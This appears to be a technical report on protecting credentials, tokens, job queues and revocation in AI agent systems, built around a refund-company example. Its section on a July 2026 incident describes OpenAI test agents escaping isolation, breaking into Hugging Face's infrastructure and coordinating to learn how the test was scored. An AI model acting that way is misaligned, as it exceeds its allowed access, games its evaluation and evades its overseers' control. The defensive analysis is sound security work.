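A manager's approval can still protect large refunds if the manager signs the exact order, amount and card on a separate device, and the payment component checks that signature itself. The attacker could avoid this check by keeping every refund below $500, and would not need genuine orders because the compromised gateway could skip the comparison with the order records.

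The payment component therefore needs some limits that the gateway cannot change. It could send refunds only to the card in the payment company's record of the original purchase, and cap total daily refunds. The company can also use software that the gateway cannot alter to compare the payment company's records with its own orders and complaints each day. This would reveal the false refunds, but only after the money had left.

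A compromised router can expose a gateway's credentials if they share a machine, even when they are separate products. Both malicious LiteLLM releases searched the whole machine for credentials, so they could have stolen the keys of a gateway running beside the router even if the gateway's code had no flaws. The refund company should run the gateway on a different machine from the router, with different credentials and administrators, and should not update the two at the same time.

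## Stolen credentials

A credential is anything a service accepts as proof of permission, such as a password, an API key or a signing key. A thief who copies a key from the router's machine can use it from anywhere, even after the company has cleaned that machine. The harm depends mainly on what the credential permits and how long it keeps working.

### Where agents keep credentials

Programs usually read their keys from configuration files or environment variables, which are settings the operating system passes to a program. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026), Chen, Zhang and colleagues studied a random sample of 17,022 skills from SkillsMP, a public marketplace. They searched the code and instructions for risky handling of credentials, ran 3,156 suspect skills with fake credentials, and manually reviewed those that seemed to leak. They confirmed leaks in 520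 skills, or 3.1%. Of these, 437 leaked because their developers were careless, and the other 83 were malicious.

Printing a credential while debugging was the most common mistake, causing 1,007 of the 1,371 problems in the careless skills. An ordinary program's printed output usually reaches only the person running it, but an agent's host program adds a skill's output to the model's context, where anyone who can talk to the agent may be able to ask for the credential. If the host saves conversations, the credential also ends up in the transcript.

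| Where the credential is | Typical contents | What a thief could do at the refund company |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables and configuration files | Model provider's API key, database password | Run models at the company's expense, or read order histories |
| Logs and program output | Access tokens and the credentials that renew them | Read and send email as the company, possibly for months |
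| Model context and transcripts | Anything a tool has printed | Whatever the printed credential permits |
| Plugin settings | Payment company's API key | Issue refunds without going through the gateway |
| Source code, command history and temporary files | Passwords, remote-login keys, signing keys | Log in to machines, or sign software in the company's name |

Chen and colleagues report that 466 of the 520 skills leaked during normal use, but their test records suggest a lower figure. 237 skills leaked in at most one of three ordinary runs, and the reviewers counted them because they leaked when their input contained planted instructions.

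Deleting an exposed credential from a file does not disable copies of it elsewhere. After developers removed credentials from their skills' source code, the same credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies of the code. To disable every copy, the service that accepts the credential must revoke it.

Many agent tools still depend on keys that work until someone revokes them. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 88% required credentials and 53% relied on fixed API keys or personal access tokens. Only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard for granting a program limited access to an account. Ganesan also cites a survey of public GitHub code that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117 still worked.

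### Why a thief resembles the agent

A payment company cannot tell from a valid API key whether a worker or a thief sent it. It can look for unusual behaviour, but agents make this harder because their ordinary work is irregular and fast, and sometimes resembles an attack. *AI Coding Agents Found Triggering Endpoint Security Rules Built to Catch Attackers* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the security company Sophos examined a week of data from computers it monitors and found that harmless coding agents had set off rules written to catch intruders, for example by decrypting passwords saved in a browser.

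Theft is easier to spot when normal use is low. A small company in Mexico normally spent about $180 a month on Google's AI services, and a stolen key ran up a bill of about $82,000 in two days, according to Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026). METR, the evaluation organisation, normally uses models so heavily that a much larger theft there went unnoticed.

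METR (2026) reports that in March 2026 one of its researchers was running agents on a personal cloud machine, behind a web application that was supposed to require a Google login. The application failed open, meaning it allowed access when its login check did not work, and it was exposed to the internet for several days. An attacker found it and asked an agent for its API key. The attacker also added a remote-login key to the machine so that they could return.

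Over three weeks, the attacker used the stolen key to consume credits worth about $600,000. The model developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR received no bill that would have exposed the theft. METR staff were also used to large experiments and to spurious error messages about usage limits, and the internal dashboard did not show everyone the requests that had hit those limits. At the time, METR had no way to set a spending limit on this kind of key. It has since added spending alerts where it can.

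The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes the attacker obtained no sensitive data. METR had kept credentials for unreleased models away from this researcher, so the narrow permissions limited the harm even though detection failed.

A key may also permit more than its owner realises. Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* describes a test by the security company Darktrace on a simulated company network. After compromising a developer's machine, the researchers used the developer's Claude API key to exchange instructions and results with a coding agent through Anthropic's own service, so all the traffic went to an address that the agent normally contacts. A standard API key could access the service's shared text storage as well as its models, but OAuth credentials could not access the storage. Darktrace tested only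 one platform, found no software flaw, and has not seen real attackers use the method.

The refund company's middleware needs a key to send conversations to a model. If the provider offers a key without access to file storage or account settings, the company should use it, because a thief who stole it would have fewer ways to hide or move data.

### What a token can limit

An API key is usually a bearer credential, which means anyone who has it can use it. OAuth access tokens are often bearer tokens too, but they can carry limits that the receiving service checks. The table shows the main fields of a token that a worker might use for the $620 refund.

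| Field | What it records | Value for the $620 refund |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | Who issued the token | The company's credential issuer |
| `sub` | Whose authority the token represents | The support manager |
| `aud` | Which service may accept it (the audience) | The payment service |
| `scope` | Which operations it permits | Create refunds |
| `exp` | When it expires | Five minutes after issue |
| `act` | Who is acting for the subject | The worker |
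| `cnf` | Which private key the sender must hold | A fingerprint of the matching public key |

The audience field stops a malicious email plugin from using its own token to issue refunds, provided the payment service checks that field. The scope stops the worker from using the refund token to change bank details. But the scope "create refunds" does not specify an order, amount or card. The Rich Authorization Requests extension lets the issuer state these details in a structured form, which brings the token closer to what the manager approved.

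Token exchange lets a program trade one token for another, usually a narrower one. Under a standard from the IETF, an internet standards body, the worker sends the issuer a `subject_token` that represents the manager and an `actor_token` that represents the worker, along with the audience and scope it wants. If policy allows the request, the issuer returns a new token whose `act` field names the worker. Without `act`, the payment service's records would look as if the manager had made the request personally. Another field, `may_act`, can specify in advance who may act for the manager.

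These records are harder to interpret when agents work across several companies. McGuinness (2026) points out in the draft standard *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications provide the `act` field but no consistent way to represent a chain of people and agents.

None of these limits stops a thief from using the token within its permissions. A sender-constrained token prevents this because it works only with proof that the sender holds its rightful user's private key. *RFC 9449*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, defines one method, called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP). With every request, the worker sends the token and a small signed statement that serves as the proof.

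| Field of the proof | What it contains | What the service checks |
|---|---|---|
| `jwk` | The worker's public key | It verifies the signature and matches the fingerprint in the token's `cnf` field |
| `htm` and `htu` | The type of web request and the address | They match the request that arrived |
| `iat` and `jti` | The time of signing and a unique identifier | The proof is recent, and the service has not seen it before |
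| `ath` | A digest of the token | The proof belongs to this token |
| `nonce` | A value the service supplied, if it requires one | The worker did not prepare the proof long in advance |

A thief who finds the token in a log cannot sign a new proof. A thief who also copies a proof can only resend it to the same address, and a service that records recent proof identifiers will refuse it.

DPoP has two important gaps for the refund company. The proof covers the request's address but not its content, so compromised middleware could change the card number and still forward a valid token and proof. Malicious code on the worker's machine may also be able to use the private key, even if secure hardware prevents the key from being copied.

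### Letting an agent use a secret it cannot read

A company can also keep credentials away from the agent entirely. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol in which the agent requests an operation, a person or other authoriser approves it, and a separate program called the custodian uses the credential to carry it out. The agent receives only the result.

For the $620 refund, the agent would write its usual payment request with a reference number instead of the API key.

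1. The custodian converts the request into a fixed format, o, which states the action, who may carry it out, when the approval expires and how many times it may be used.
2. The custodian adds a random value, r, that works only once, and sends both to the manager's device.
3. The device displays the operation. If the manager approves, a passkey on the device signs a digest of the operation and the random value. A passkey is a private key that the device uses only after the person confirms, for example with a fingerprint.
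4. The same confirmation produces a key that can unlock the custodian's encrypted secrets. The device sends it to the custodian over an encrypted connection.
5. The custodian checks the signature, unlocks the payment key, sends the refund request and returns the result to the agent.

The manager's passkey signs

β = H(DS ‖ r ‖ H(o))

where H computes a digest, ‖ joins values together, and DS is a fixed label that prevents reuse of the signature for another purpose. As in AID-Guard, any change to the refund changes its digest, so the signature no longer matches.

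Yu and colleagues consider an attacker who controls the agent and the network. A stronger version can also read the custodian's stored data, or its memory while it is working. They define seven properties that a complete solution should have:

- Every operation traces back to an approval.
- An approval covers only the operation it describes.
- Nobody can use an approval more often, or for longer, than its author allowed.
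- Taking over the agent does not reveal the secret.
- Copying the custodian's stored data does not reveal the secret.
- Reading the custodian's memory does not reveal the secret.
- A secret stolen in one period gives no authority in another.

Yu and colleagues argue mathematically that SUDP has all of these properties except protection against an attacker who reads the custodian's memory. That protection requires special hardware. The last property also depends on the outside service, because the payment company must revoke old keys when the refund company replaces them. The proofs assume that the manager's device displays the operation correctly and that the fixed format includes every detail that matters. They leave machine-checked proofs to later work.

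In their speed test, a request through the custodian took 1.21 milliseconds on average, compared with 0.45 milliseconds for a direct request with a bearer token. The test used software in place of the passkey and nobody had to read anything, so it shows that the cryptography adds little time but not how long approvals take.

The refund company doesn't want staff to approve every refund below $500. SUDP allows a standing approval that covers repeated operations for a limited time, but this weakens the protection. A compromised agent could request any refund within the standing approval, but it still could not copy the payment key. The custodian would also have to keep the unlocking key available until the approval expires, which gives someone who breaks into the custodian more time to steal the secret.

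Ganesan's Agent Authenticator replaces shared secrets instead of hiding them. A program separate from the agent creates a different private key for each agent and service, and stores each key in secure hardware. A person uses a passkey to sign a mandate, which states which services and actions the agent's key may be used for, which actions need fresh approval, and when the permission ends.

When the agent contacts a service, the authenticator signs a record that includes the service's address, a one-time challenge from the service, the action, a digest of the mandate and a counter that must rise each time. The software that runs the agent takes the address from the live connection, so injected text cannot make the model request a signature for one site and use it at another. If the record passes its checks, the service issues a short-lived token that uses DPoP.

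Ganesan considers four attackers: someone who plants text, malicious code on the same machine, someone who operates or monitors servers the agent contacts, and someone who alters the software image of a cloud machine. The table compares the two designs, but some entries are inferences from them and none is a test result.

| Attacker | SUDP | Agent Authenticator |
|---|---|---|
| Plants text that controls the agent | Can propose operations, but each needs an approval that covers it | Can request actions within the mandate |
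| Runs code on the agent's machine | Cannot read the secret if the custodian runs elsewhere | Cannot copy the key, but may get signatures if the system cannot identify the requesting program |
| Intercepts traffic | Cannot reuse a captured approval | Cannot reuse a captured signature |
| Copies the key holder's stored data | Gets encrypted secrets | Gets no private keys if hardware holds them |
| Controls the machine that uses the key | Can read the secret during use | Can obtain signatures; the design excludes an attacker with administrator access |

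Ganesan has not built the full system, but assesses how it would have handled five real incidents or groups of incidents, and concludes that it would have blocked three and contained two. In one of the three, malicious software packages took 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. The reasoning is sound in that a thief cannot copy a file that does not exist, but the conclusion depends on every service those developers used accepting the new kind of key.

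SUDP would be easier for the refund company to adopt because the payment company can keep accepting the existing API key. Agent Authenticator would protect better against copying, but the payment company would have to support it. Ganesan allows for a broker that obtains old-style tokens from services that don't support Agent Authenticator. The broker then has to protect those tokens much as SUDP's custodian does.

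### How long a stolen token works

Suppose a thief steals an access token with 50 minutes left, and the company revokes it after 20. Each service keeps its own copy of the revocation list and refreshes it every 5 minutes. A service that refreshed just before the revocation will accept the token for almost 5 minutes more, so the thief can use it for up to 25 minutes. In general,

W = min(L, t + c)

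where W is the longest time the thief can use the token, L is its remaining life, t is the time until revocation, and c is the time between refreshes. Here W is the smaller of 50 and 25.

If the token lasted only 5 minutes, the thief could use it for at most 5 minutes, even if nobody noticed the theft. But an agent that works all day has to renew such tokens, often with a longer-lived credential called a refresh token. A thief who also has the refresh token can get a new access token just before the company revokes the refresh token at minute 20. That last access token works until minute 25, so the shorter lifetime gives no advantage over the 50-minute token.

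The company should therefore store refresh tokens separately from access tokens and bind them to a private key, which DPoP supports. Five-minute tokens for 600 workers would require about two renewals a second. The credential issuer could probably handle that rate, but an outage longer than five minutes would leave every worker without a valid token.

The gateway could process 12,000 automated refund requests from a thief in five minutes and 60,000 in 25 minutes, so the company would still need to limit total refunds.

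For a key that never expires, L has no limit, so how long an attacker can use it depends on how quickly someone notices. METR's attacker had three weeks. In August 2025, attackers used OAuth tokens stolen from Drift, a chat product owned by the sales software company Salesloft, for at least ten days. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that between 8 and 18 August they exported data from Drift customers' accounts on Salesforce, which hosts customer records. The customers had given Drift standing access, so the attackers did not need to break into any customer's systems. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August.

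The attackers also searched the exported records for Amazon keys and passwords. Revoking Drift's tokens did not disable these, so each customer had to work out which credentials its records contained and replace them too.

### Replacing keys while an intruder still has access

Replacing credentials one at a time can fail if the intruder can read the new ones. Aqua Security, which develops the Trivy scanner, explained the March 2026 attack that later reached LiteLLM by saying that it had replaced its credentials after an earlier breach, but not all at once, and the attacker may have obtained some of the replacements. The attacker then redirected 75 of the 76 version labels of one Trivy component to malicious code, according to Darktrace's *When trust becomes the attack surface*.

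Suppose an intruder has stolen the refund company's payment key and a login to the store where it keeps its keys. The company replaces the payment key at 10:00 and the login at 10:30. At 10:10 the intruder uses the old login to read the new payment key. By 10:30 the company has replaced everything it knows the intruder stole, but the intruder can still issue refunds with the new key.

Replacing the login first would have prevented this. The general rule is to start with credentials that can read, issue or reset others, and to end any sessions the intruder has already opened with them. Sometimes no order is safe, for example when the login can be recovered through an email account whose password is in the same store. The company then has to suspend all the affected credentials together before issuing new ones, and customers get no refunds in the meantime.

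Issuing a replacement key does not disable the old one. Someone has to revoke the old key, which nobody did with LiteLLM's exposed master key. Restoring an old backup can also undo the revocation.

METR revoked all of the researcher's access and stopped the compromised machine before replacing every credential on it. If METR had replaced only the API key and left the machine running, the attacker could have logged back in with the remote-login key and copied the new API key.

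## Compromised queue workers and jobs that outlive their authority

Revoking a stolen key stops new requests that use it, but not the refunds that the gateway has already authorised and stored. Those jobs stay in the queue until workers carry them out with their own credentials, so a company that has just cut off a compromised agent may keep paying refunds that the agent requested. An attacker who controls a worker can also misuse decisions that the gateway made correctly.

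### How a job queue works

When a worker takes a job, the queue hides it from the other workers for a fixed period, called a lease. If the worker confirms completion before the lease ends, the queue deletes the job. Otherwise, the queue delivers the job to another worker.

A crashed worker and a slow one look the same to a queue, so it sometimes delivers the same job twice. Suppose a worker's lease on a job lasts 60 seconds. The worker sends the $620 refund for the espresso machine after 55 seconds, and the payment provider takes ten seconds to reply. By then a second worker has taken the job, and the customer may receive $1,240. The queue could delete each job as soon as a worker takes it, but then a crash would lose the refund. Many queues instead allow occasional repeats, which engineers call at-least-once delivery. The company can make these repeats harmless by using the job's number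 as the idempotency key for the payment.

An authorisation can also go out of date while a job waits in the queue. Suppose the gateway authorises the $620 refund at 14:00 and a worker reaches it at 18:00. In between, a colleague may have sent the customer a new machine, or the company may have withdrawn the agent's permission. The company could have the gateway check every job again just before payment, but at 40 checks a second, two checks per refund would limit the gateway to 20 refunds a second.

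Putting an expiry time in each job takes fewer resources. A job that expires after an hour cannot pay out at 18:00, and the gateway has to authorise the refund again. When the queue is several hours long, however, most jobs would expire before a worker reached them, and managers would have to approve the refunds again.

### What a compromised worker can do

A compromised worker is well placed to cause harm because it acts after the gateway's check and before the payment. The table lists what an attacker who controls one worker could do. The limits in the last column are inferences from the designs.

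| Action | Example at the refund company | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Read jobs | Copies customers' names and orders | Jobs that contain only what the payment needs |
| Forge a job | Creates a $450 refund to a fraudster | A signature that only the gateway can make |
| Alter a job | Changes the card on the $620 refund | The same signature, checked after the job leaves the worker |
| Repeat a job | Submits the $620 refund twice | A shared record of completed jobs |
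| Delay a job | Holds a refund until after the company has reversed its decision | An expiry time in the job |
| Drop a job | Confirms a refund without paying it | A daily comparison with the payment company's records |
| Misreport a result | Reports a failure after paying, so that staff pay again | A result taken directly from the payment company |
| Use its own credentials | Issues refunds for which no job exists | Credentials that work for one job only |

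### Shared secrets and signatures

The company can detect forged and altered jobs if the gateway adds a value that proves where each job came from. One way to compute that value is with a message authentication code, which uses a secret key:

t = MAC_K(j)

Here j is the job, K is the secret and t is the code stored with the job. To check a job, a program computes the code again with K and compares it with t, so any program that can check a code can also create one. If all 600 workers hold K, an attacker who controls one can forge a refund of any amount to any card, and it will pass every check that uses K.

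The secret is more likely to leak when more workers hold it. If each worker had a 0.1% chance of being compromised in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one compromise among 600 would be 1 − 0.999^600, or about 45%. In practice the workers run the same software, so an attacker who finds a flaw in one can probably use it on all of them.

With a digital signature, the gateway signs each job with a private key that only it holds, and everyone else checks the signature with a public key. A worker can read the public key but cannot use it to sign anything. Recovery is also easier because the public key isn't secret and doesn't need replacing after a worker is compromised. With a shared secret, the company would have to replace the secret on every worker and reissue the jobs still in the queue.

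If each worker had its own secret, someone with one worker's secret could forge only jobs addressed to that worker. But the gateway would then have to assign each job to a worker in advance, and the company would lose the main convenience of a queue.

A signature doesn't protect against an attacker who controls the worker if only the worker checks it, because the attacker can skip the check. The component that holds the payment credential has to check the signature itself and take the order, amount and card from the signed job. It should also derive the idempotency key from that job, so that the worker can't submit the same refund again under a new key.

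### The delegation experiment

*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) tested both kinds of proof in a chain of agents. Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that lets agents built by different organisations exchange tasks. In the experiment, a client asks a patient's agent to claim a healthcare reimbursement. The patient's agent passes the claim to a hospital's agent, which validates it and sends it to an insurer's agent.

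The insurer's agent can confirm that the request came from the hospital's agent. That does not prove that the patient's agent authorised the amount. The design therefore adds three layers of evidence:

- signed information about the agent that is making the current request;
- a record of the original authority, with a digest of the approved details, the expected chain of agents, an expiry time and a value that works only once;
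- a signature on each request, made with the sender's own private key.

A message authentication code protects the record of authority, and the programs that create or check these records share its secret.

The prototype rejected 14 of 15 attacks, including changed amounts, impersonated senders, expired records and replayed requests. The remaining attack expanded the permissions that the patient's agent had delegated to the hospital's agent, letting it approve reimbursements. The check on the chain accepted this because it compared the names and order of the agents but not their permissions. Donno and colleagues ran that check in isolation, and an attacker without the shared secret could not have used the gap against the whole system. They also repeated five of the rejected attacks 100 times each, with the same result every time. Because the checks are deterministic, the repeats provide little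 evidence about other attacks.

A separate test covered a malicious but authorised intermediary. The hospital's agent had the shared secret as well as its own signing key. It raised the approved maximum from €120 to €9,000, recomputed the digest and the code, and signed the new request as itself. The request passed every check, including the insurer's own application checks. The code proved only that someone with the secret had produced the record.

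If the gateway protected jobs with a shared secret, each of the refund company's workers would be in the same position as the hospital's agent. Donno and colleagues suggest remedies that include preserving the originator's signature along the whole chain, as the gateway's signature does, and using a credential whose scope an intermediary can narrow but not widen.

Donno and colleagues did not test how well the protection against repeats works when two copies of a request arrive at once, or when several machines check requests in parallel. Each program in the prototype kept its list of used values in its own memory, and a restart cleared the list. If each of the 600 workers kept its own list, a second worker would have no record that the first had already paid a refund. The payment component needs one lasting record that it updates in a single step, like the record in which AID-Guard marks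 a credential as claimed.

The three layers added little overhead. Processing all of them took a median of 5.11 milliseconds, excluding network delays, and they increased the message size from 513 to 3,870 bytes.

### Credentials for a single job

Signing jobs doesn't limit what a worker can do with its own credentials. If a worker holds a standing credential with the scope "create refunds" and the payment company accepts it directly, an attacker who compromises the worker can bypass the queue and issue refunds that no job describes.

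The company can replace the standing credential with one for each job. The worker shows the signed job to the credential issuer, which checks the gateway's signature and confirms that no other worker has claimed the job. The issuer then returns a token for that order, amount and card. The token expires within minutes and works only with the worker's private key. Someone who stole the token could at worst pay a refund that the gateway had already approved.

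If all refunds go through a payment component that the company owns, the worker may not need a payment credential. The component can treat the signed job as permission for one refund. Anyone who copied the job from the queue could submit it, but the component would pay the refund only once, to the approved card.

Neither arrangement stops a worker from reading, delaying or dropping the jobs it takes. One worker can also take far more than a 600th of the jobs. Suppose honest workers need 30 seconds for each job, so 599 of them finish about 20 a second. If a compromised worker takes 10 jobs a second and confirms them without paying, it will remove about a third of the refunds leaving the queue for as long as jobs are waiting. The company can cap how many jobs a worker may take per minute. It can also keep a refund open until the payment company, rather than the worker, reports the payment.

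### Why cancelling a task does not stop its jobs

Suppose the company discovers at 14:05 that its agent is compromised. It cancels the agent's task, stops its process and revokes its token. Each step reports success, but fifty refunds that the agent requested are still in progress.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains why none of these steps is enough. Both MCP and A2A treat cancellation as a request to stop, since a service may already have started something it cannot reverse. The table applies this argument to the refund company.

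| Step | What it establishes | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the task | A service received the request and may have acted on it | A worker takes a job that the gateway stored earlier |
| Stop the agent's process | That process has ended | The queue delivers its jobs as usual |
| Revoke the agent's token | Services that check the token will refuse it | Workers use their own credentials, or tokens issued from the first one |
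| Confirm that one service has no open work | That service was idle when it reported | A message on its way from another service arrives afterwards |

The problem also occurs in real agent frameworks. Zhu and Wang cite *Stop Means Stop*, a study of the frameworks' stop controls, which found tasks that continued after a cancellation or timeout, and actions that ran again.

Deleting every job the agent ever touched could remove some that have another valid basis. For example, a customer may have asked both the agent and a member of staff for the same refund, and both may have had the authority to grant it.

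### Root-scoped quiescence

Zhu and Wang propose a way to establish that one withdrawn permission can no longer cause anything new. They call the original permission a "root" and use "root-scoped quiescence" for the state in which it has no remaining effect. The rest of the system can keep working.

The method depends on an epoch, a counter that only rises. Every permission records the epoch in which the company issued it, so a service can reject old permissions by comparing two numbers. At the refund company, the gateway would include the epoch in each signed job so a worker could not change it.

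Suppose the agent's permission belongs to epoch 7. Withdrawing it involves five steps.

1. **Raise the epoch.** A central record retires epoch 7 and moves to epoch 8 in one operation. It also fixes a list of every service involved and every message in transit. From then on nobody can issue or extend authority under epoch 7, but workers can still carry out existing jobs.
2. **Find the dependent work.** The system identifies every job, token, timer and reservation that relies on the retired permission.
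3. **Install fences.** Each service that can make a change take effect starts to reject authority from epoch 7. The payment component's fence is the one that stops late refunds. Each service decides from its own log whether a request came before or after its fence, so the services do not need synchronised clocks.
4. **Account for messages in transit.** Every message has a unique identity and must end in exactly one way: a service accepted it, a fence rejected it, or it expired under an enforced deadline.
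5. **Combine the evidence.** A separate program checks the signed reports from all the services and decides whether the permission has lost its effect.

Step 4 requires

π(O) = T = π(B)

where T is the list of messages fixed in step 1, O contains the records of messages sent, B contains the records of how each one ended, and π reduces a record to the message's identity. Comparing identities is safer than comparing totals. If one message disappeared and another arrived twice, the totals would still agree.

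The final check has three possible results. "Quiescent" means the evidence is complete and nothing remains open. "Not quiescent" means the check has found something still open. "Indeterminate" means evidence is missing or contradictory, and no timeout or number of retries can turn that result into a success.

Suppose the payment component accepted three of the company's 50 refunds before its fence was in place and rejected 46 afterwards. A worker had taken the last one and crashed. If the records are complete and show that job as open, the answer is "not quiescent". Once the lease ends, another worker submits the job, the fence rejects it, and the answer can change to "quiescent". If the payment component is unreachable and nobody can confirm that its fence exists, the answer is "indeterminate". The three accepted refunds stay paid because the method accounts for earlier effects but does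 not reverse them.

A job whose original permission has lapsed can continue under a second valid permission only if the system explicitly makes a new authorisation decision under that permission and leaves the operation unchanged. For example, if either the agent or a member of staff could have authorised a $300 refund and the agent loses its permission, the job may continue under the staff member's current permission. A $620 refund that needs both the agent's permission and a manager's approval must stop, because the approval alone is not enough.

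Zhu and Wang prove that the checker never wrongly returns "quiescent" if nine assumptions hold. The most demanding is that the list of services covers every route by which the old authority could act. If the company left a plugin with its own payment key off the list, the answer could be wrong, much as AID-Guard would miss a route that its maintainer had not registered. The proof also excludes an attacker who controls the component that enforces a fence.

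Some outside services offer no way to install a fence or look up what happened to a request, so the only sound answer for them is "indeterminate". The refund company can enforce the fence itself if every refund passes through its own payment component, but it would still need the payment company's records to resolve a payment whose reply was lost. The fence must also survive a restore, since an old backup could bring back epoch 7.

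### Tests of late actions

Zhu and Wang built a small version of the system and ran 17 cases. In the most informative cases, a worker had scheduled an action before the controller intervened. The worker acknowledged the cancellation and then attempted the action anyway.

| Intervention | Runs | Result of the late action |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 | Accepted in both |
| Cancellation and a new epoch | 1 | Accepted |
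| Cancellation, a new epoch and a fence | 2 | Rejected in both |
| The same, followed by a restart | 1 | Rejected |
| The same, with a process that had loaded the old state | 1 | Rejected |

The action and its timing were the same in the first three rows, so the fence explains the difference. Raising the epoch without configuring the payment component to enforce it would not have stopped the refunds. The last two rows, run on only one machine, cover the restarts that Donno and colleagues did not test.

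The other cases covered matters such as open jobs, messages in transit and missing evidence. All 17 ended as Zhu and Wang had specified in advance. A separately written checker agreed with every result and rejected 44 records that the researchers had falsified while keeping the digests consistent.

These tests show that the rules work as written in a very small setting. The worker was a real process, but its "actions" were entries in a local file, and the tests used no network, outside provider, credential or payment. A real queue or payment service may not supply the evidence that the method needs, and Zhu and Wang claim no results for one. The tests also didn't measure how often a busy company would get "indeterminate" as its answer, which would matter a lot to people waiting for refunds.

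### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face's intruders gained much of their access through compromised workers, which process datasets that users upload to the platform. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of these workers.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with some safeguards switched off and in an environment that it intended to isolate from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, most of the activity came from an internal research model that the company had trained to be persistent. The agents escaped the environment through a service that supplied them with software packages, found Hugging Face users' credentials that were already public, and used those credentials to upload a malicious dataset.

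METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers to the test. METR concluded in August that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked, and that they joined despite recognising that the attack was outside their task. The counts are approximate because two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research had only six days at OpenAI and relied on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts.

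#### Reach and credentials

The credentials on a worker's machine matter more to an attacker than the worker's code. One agent used a compromised worker's own token to read a secret belonging to the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters. With that secret, the agent listed about 54 destinations and read the inventory of one cluster with access equivalent to an administrator's. The agents had high-level access in several clusters less than 13 hours after first running code on a single worker.

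Another agent obtained temporary credentials from a different worker's machine. The credentials let it read details of that machine and the programs on it, but Hugging Face's systems denied its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. Both agents had started from a compromised worker, and how far each could go depended largely on the permissions of the credentials it found.

The agents also downloaded four private code repositories and took credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging. One agent forged a token with Hugging Face's signing material and used it to download a private file from a user's account. Anyone who held that material could create tokens that other systems accepted, as with a secret shared among job workers.

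The agents reached much more than they took. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's account that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets apparently related to the tests. They also read some operational records of search queries. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company found no tampering with public models or datasets and verified that its published software was clean. An intruder with other aims could have done more with the same access, so the small loss of data is not good evidence that the internal boundaries worked.

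#### Containment

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity by its agents. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes the compromised package service offline and revokes the agents' credentials. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests. |
| 11–13 July | Agents run code on Hugging Face's workers and enter other systems. |
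| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI receives another alert, stops the test and connects its agents with the intrusion. |
| 23 July | OpenAI's staff report that everything running the research model's family has shut down. |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds another version of the model in use and shuts it down. |

There may have been an earlier chance to intervene. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that an independent researcher found signs of OpenAI's agents probing the site from two users' accounts on 13 May. Researchers who reviewed the evidence found no sign of a breach at that time.

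Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let datasets run code, rebuilt the affected machines, and revoked and replaced the credentials involved. It then began replacing other secrets as a precaution and tightened its rules on what may run in its clusters. By the time OpenAI contacted the company on 20 July about credentials it had found in its agents' files, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. The intrusion had taken place over a weekend, and Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

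Containment was harder at OpenAI because stolen authority outlasted the agents' original access. On 19 July, agents running a different model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in a shared cache, and used it to create a new administrator token for the package service. Replacing the signing key and making the service reject tokens signed with the old one would have prevented this, whereas stopping the earlier agents would not have. OpenAI's account of what was running had also omitted the model version it found on 29 July, a kind of gap that Zhu and Wang exclude by assuming a complete list.

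Signing jobs would not have prevented the intrusion, because the workers were processing user-uploaded datasets, as intended. The refund company's payment jobs are safer in this respect, since each contains only an order, an amount and a card. If its workers also opened the photographs of broken appliances that customers email, the company should give that work to separate workers with no access to payment credentials or the refund queue.

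## Stale backups and restored authority

When a company withdraws authority, it relies on a record to keep it withdrawn, such as an entry on the revocation list, a raised epoch for queued jobs, or a mark on an approval that a worker has used. Restoring a backup replaces these records with older ones. An attacker who kept a copy of a revoked key can benefit without access to the backup, just by trying the key again after the restore.

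### A restore at the refund company

Suppose the company discovers at 10:00 that someone has copied the key its agent uses to contact the gateway. It adds the key to the revocation list and gives the agent a new one. A disk fails at 14:30, and at 15:00 the company restores the copy from 02:00. The backup software has worked correctly, since every restored record matches what the company had at 02:00, but thirteen hours of changes are missing.

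| Record | What happened after 02:00 | After the restore |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation list | The company revoked the copied key at 10:00 | The gateway accepts the copied key |
| Approval records | A worker used the approval for the $620 refund at 02:10 | The approval appears unused |
| Queue | Workers paid the 900 refunds that were waiting at 02:00 | All 900 jobs are waiting again |
| Policy | At 11:00 the company began to require a matching complaint for each refund | The gateway allows refunds without a complaint |

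If the policy also lists the keys the gateway accepts, the gateway will now reject the agent's new key and accept the old, stolen one.

For most data, an old copy is much better than nothing. A product catalogue restored from a 02:00 backup is nearly right, and staff can re-enter the missing changes when they notice them. Mistakes in records of authority are harder to notice. If the restore removes a permission that the company granted at noon, someone will soon complain that they can't work, but if it removes the revocation of a stolen key, the key works again and nothing appears to be wrong.

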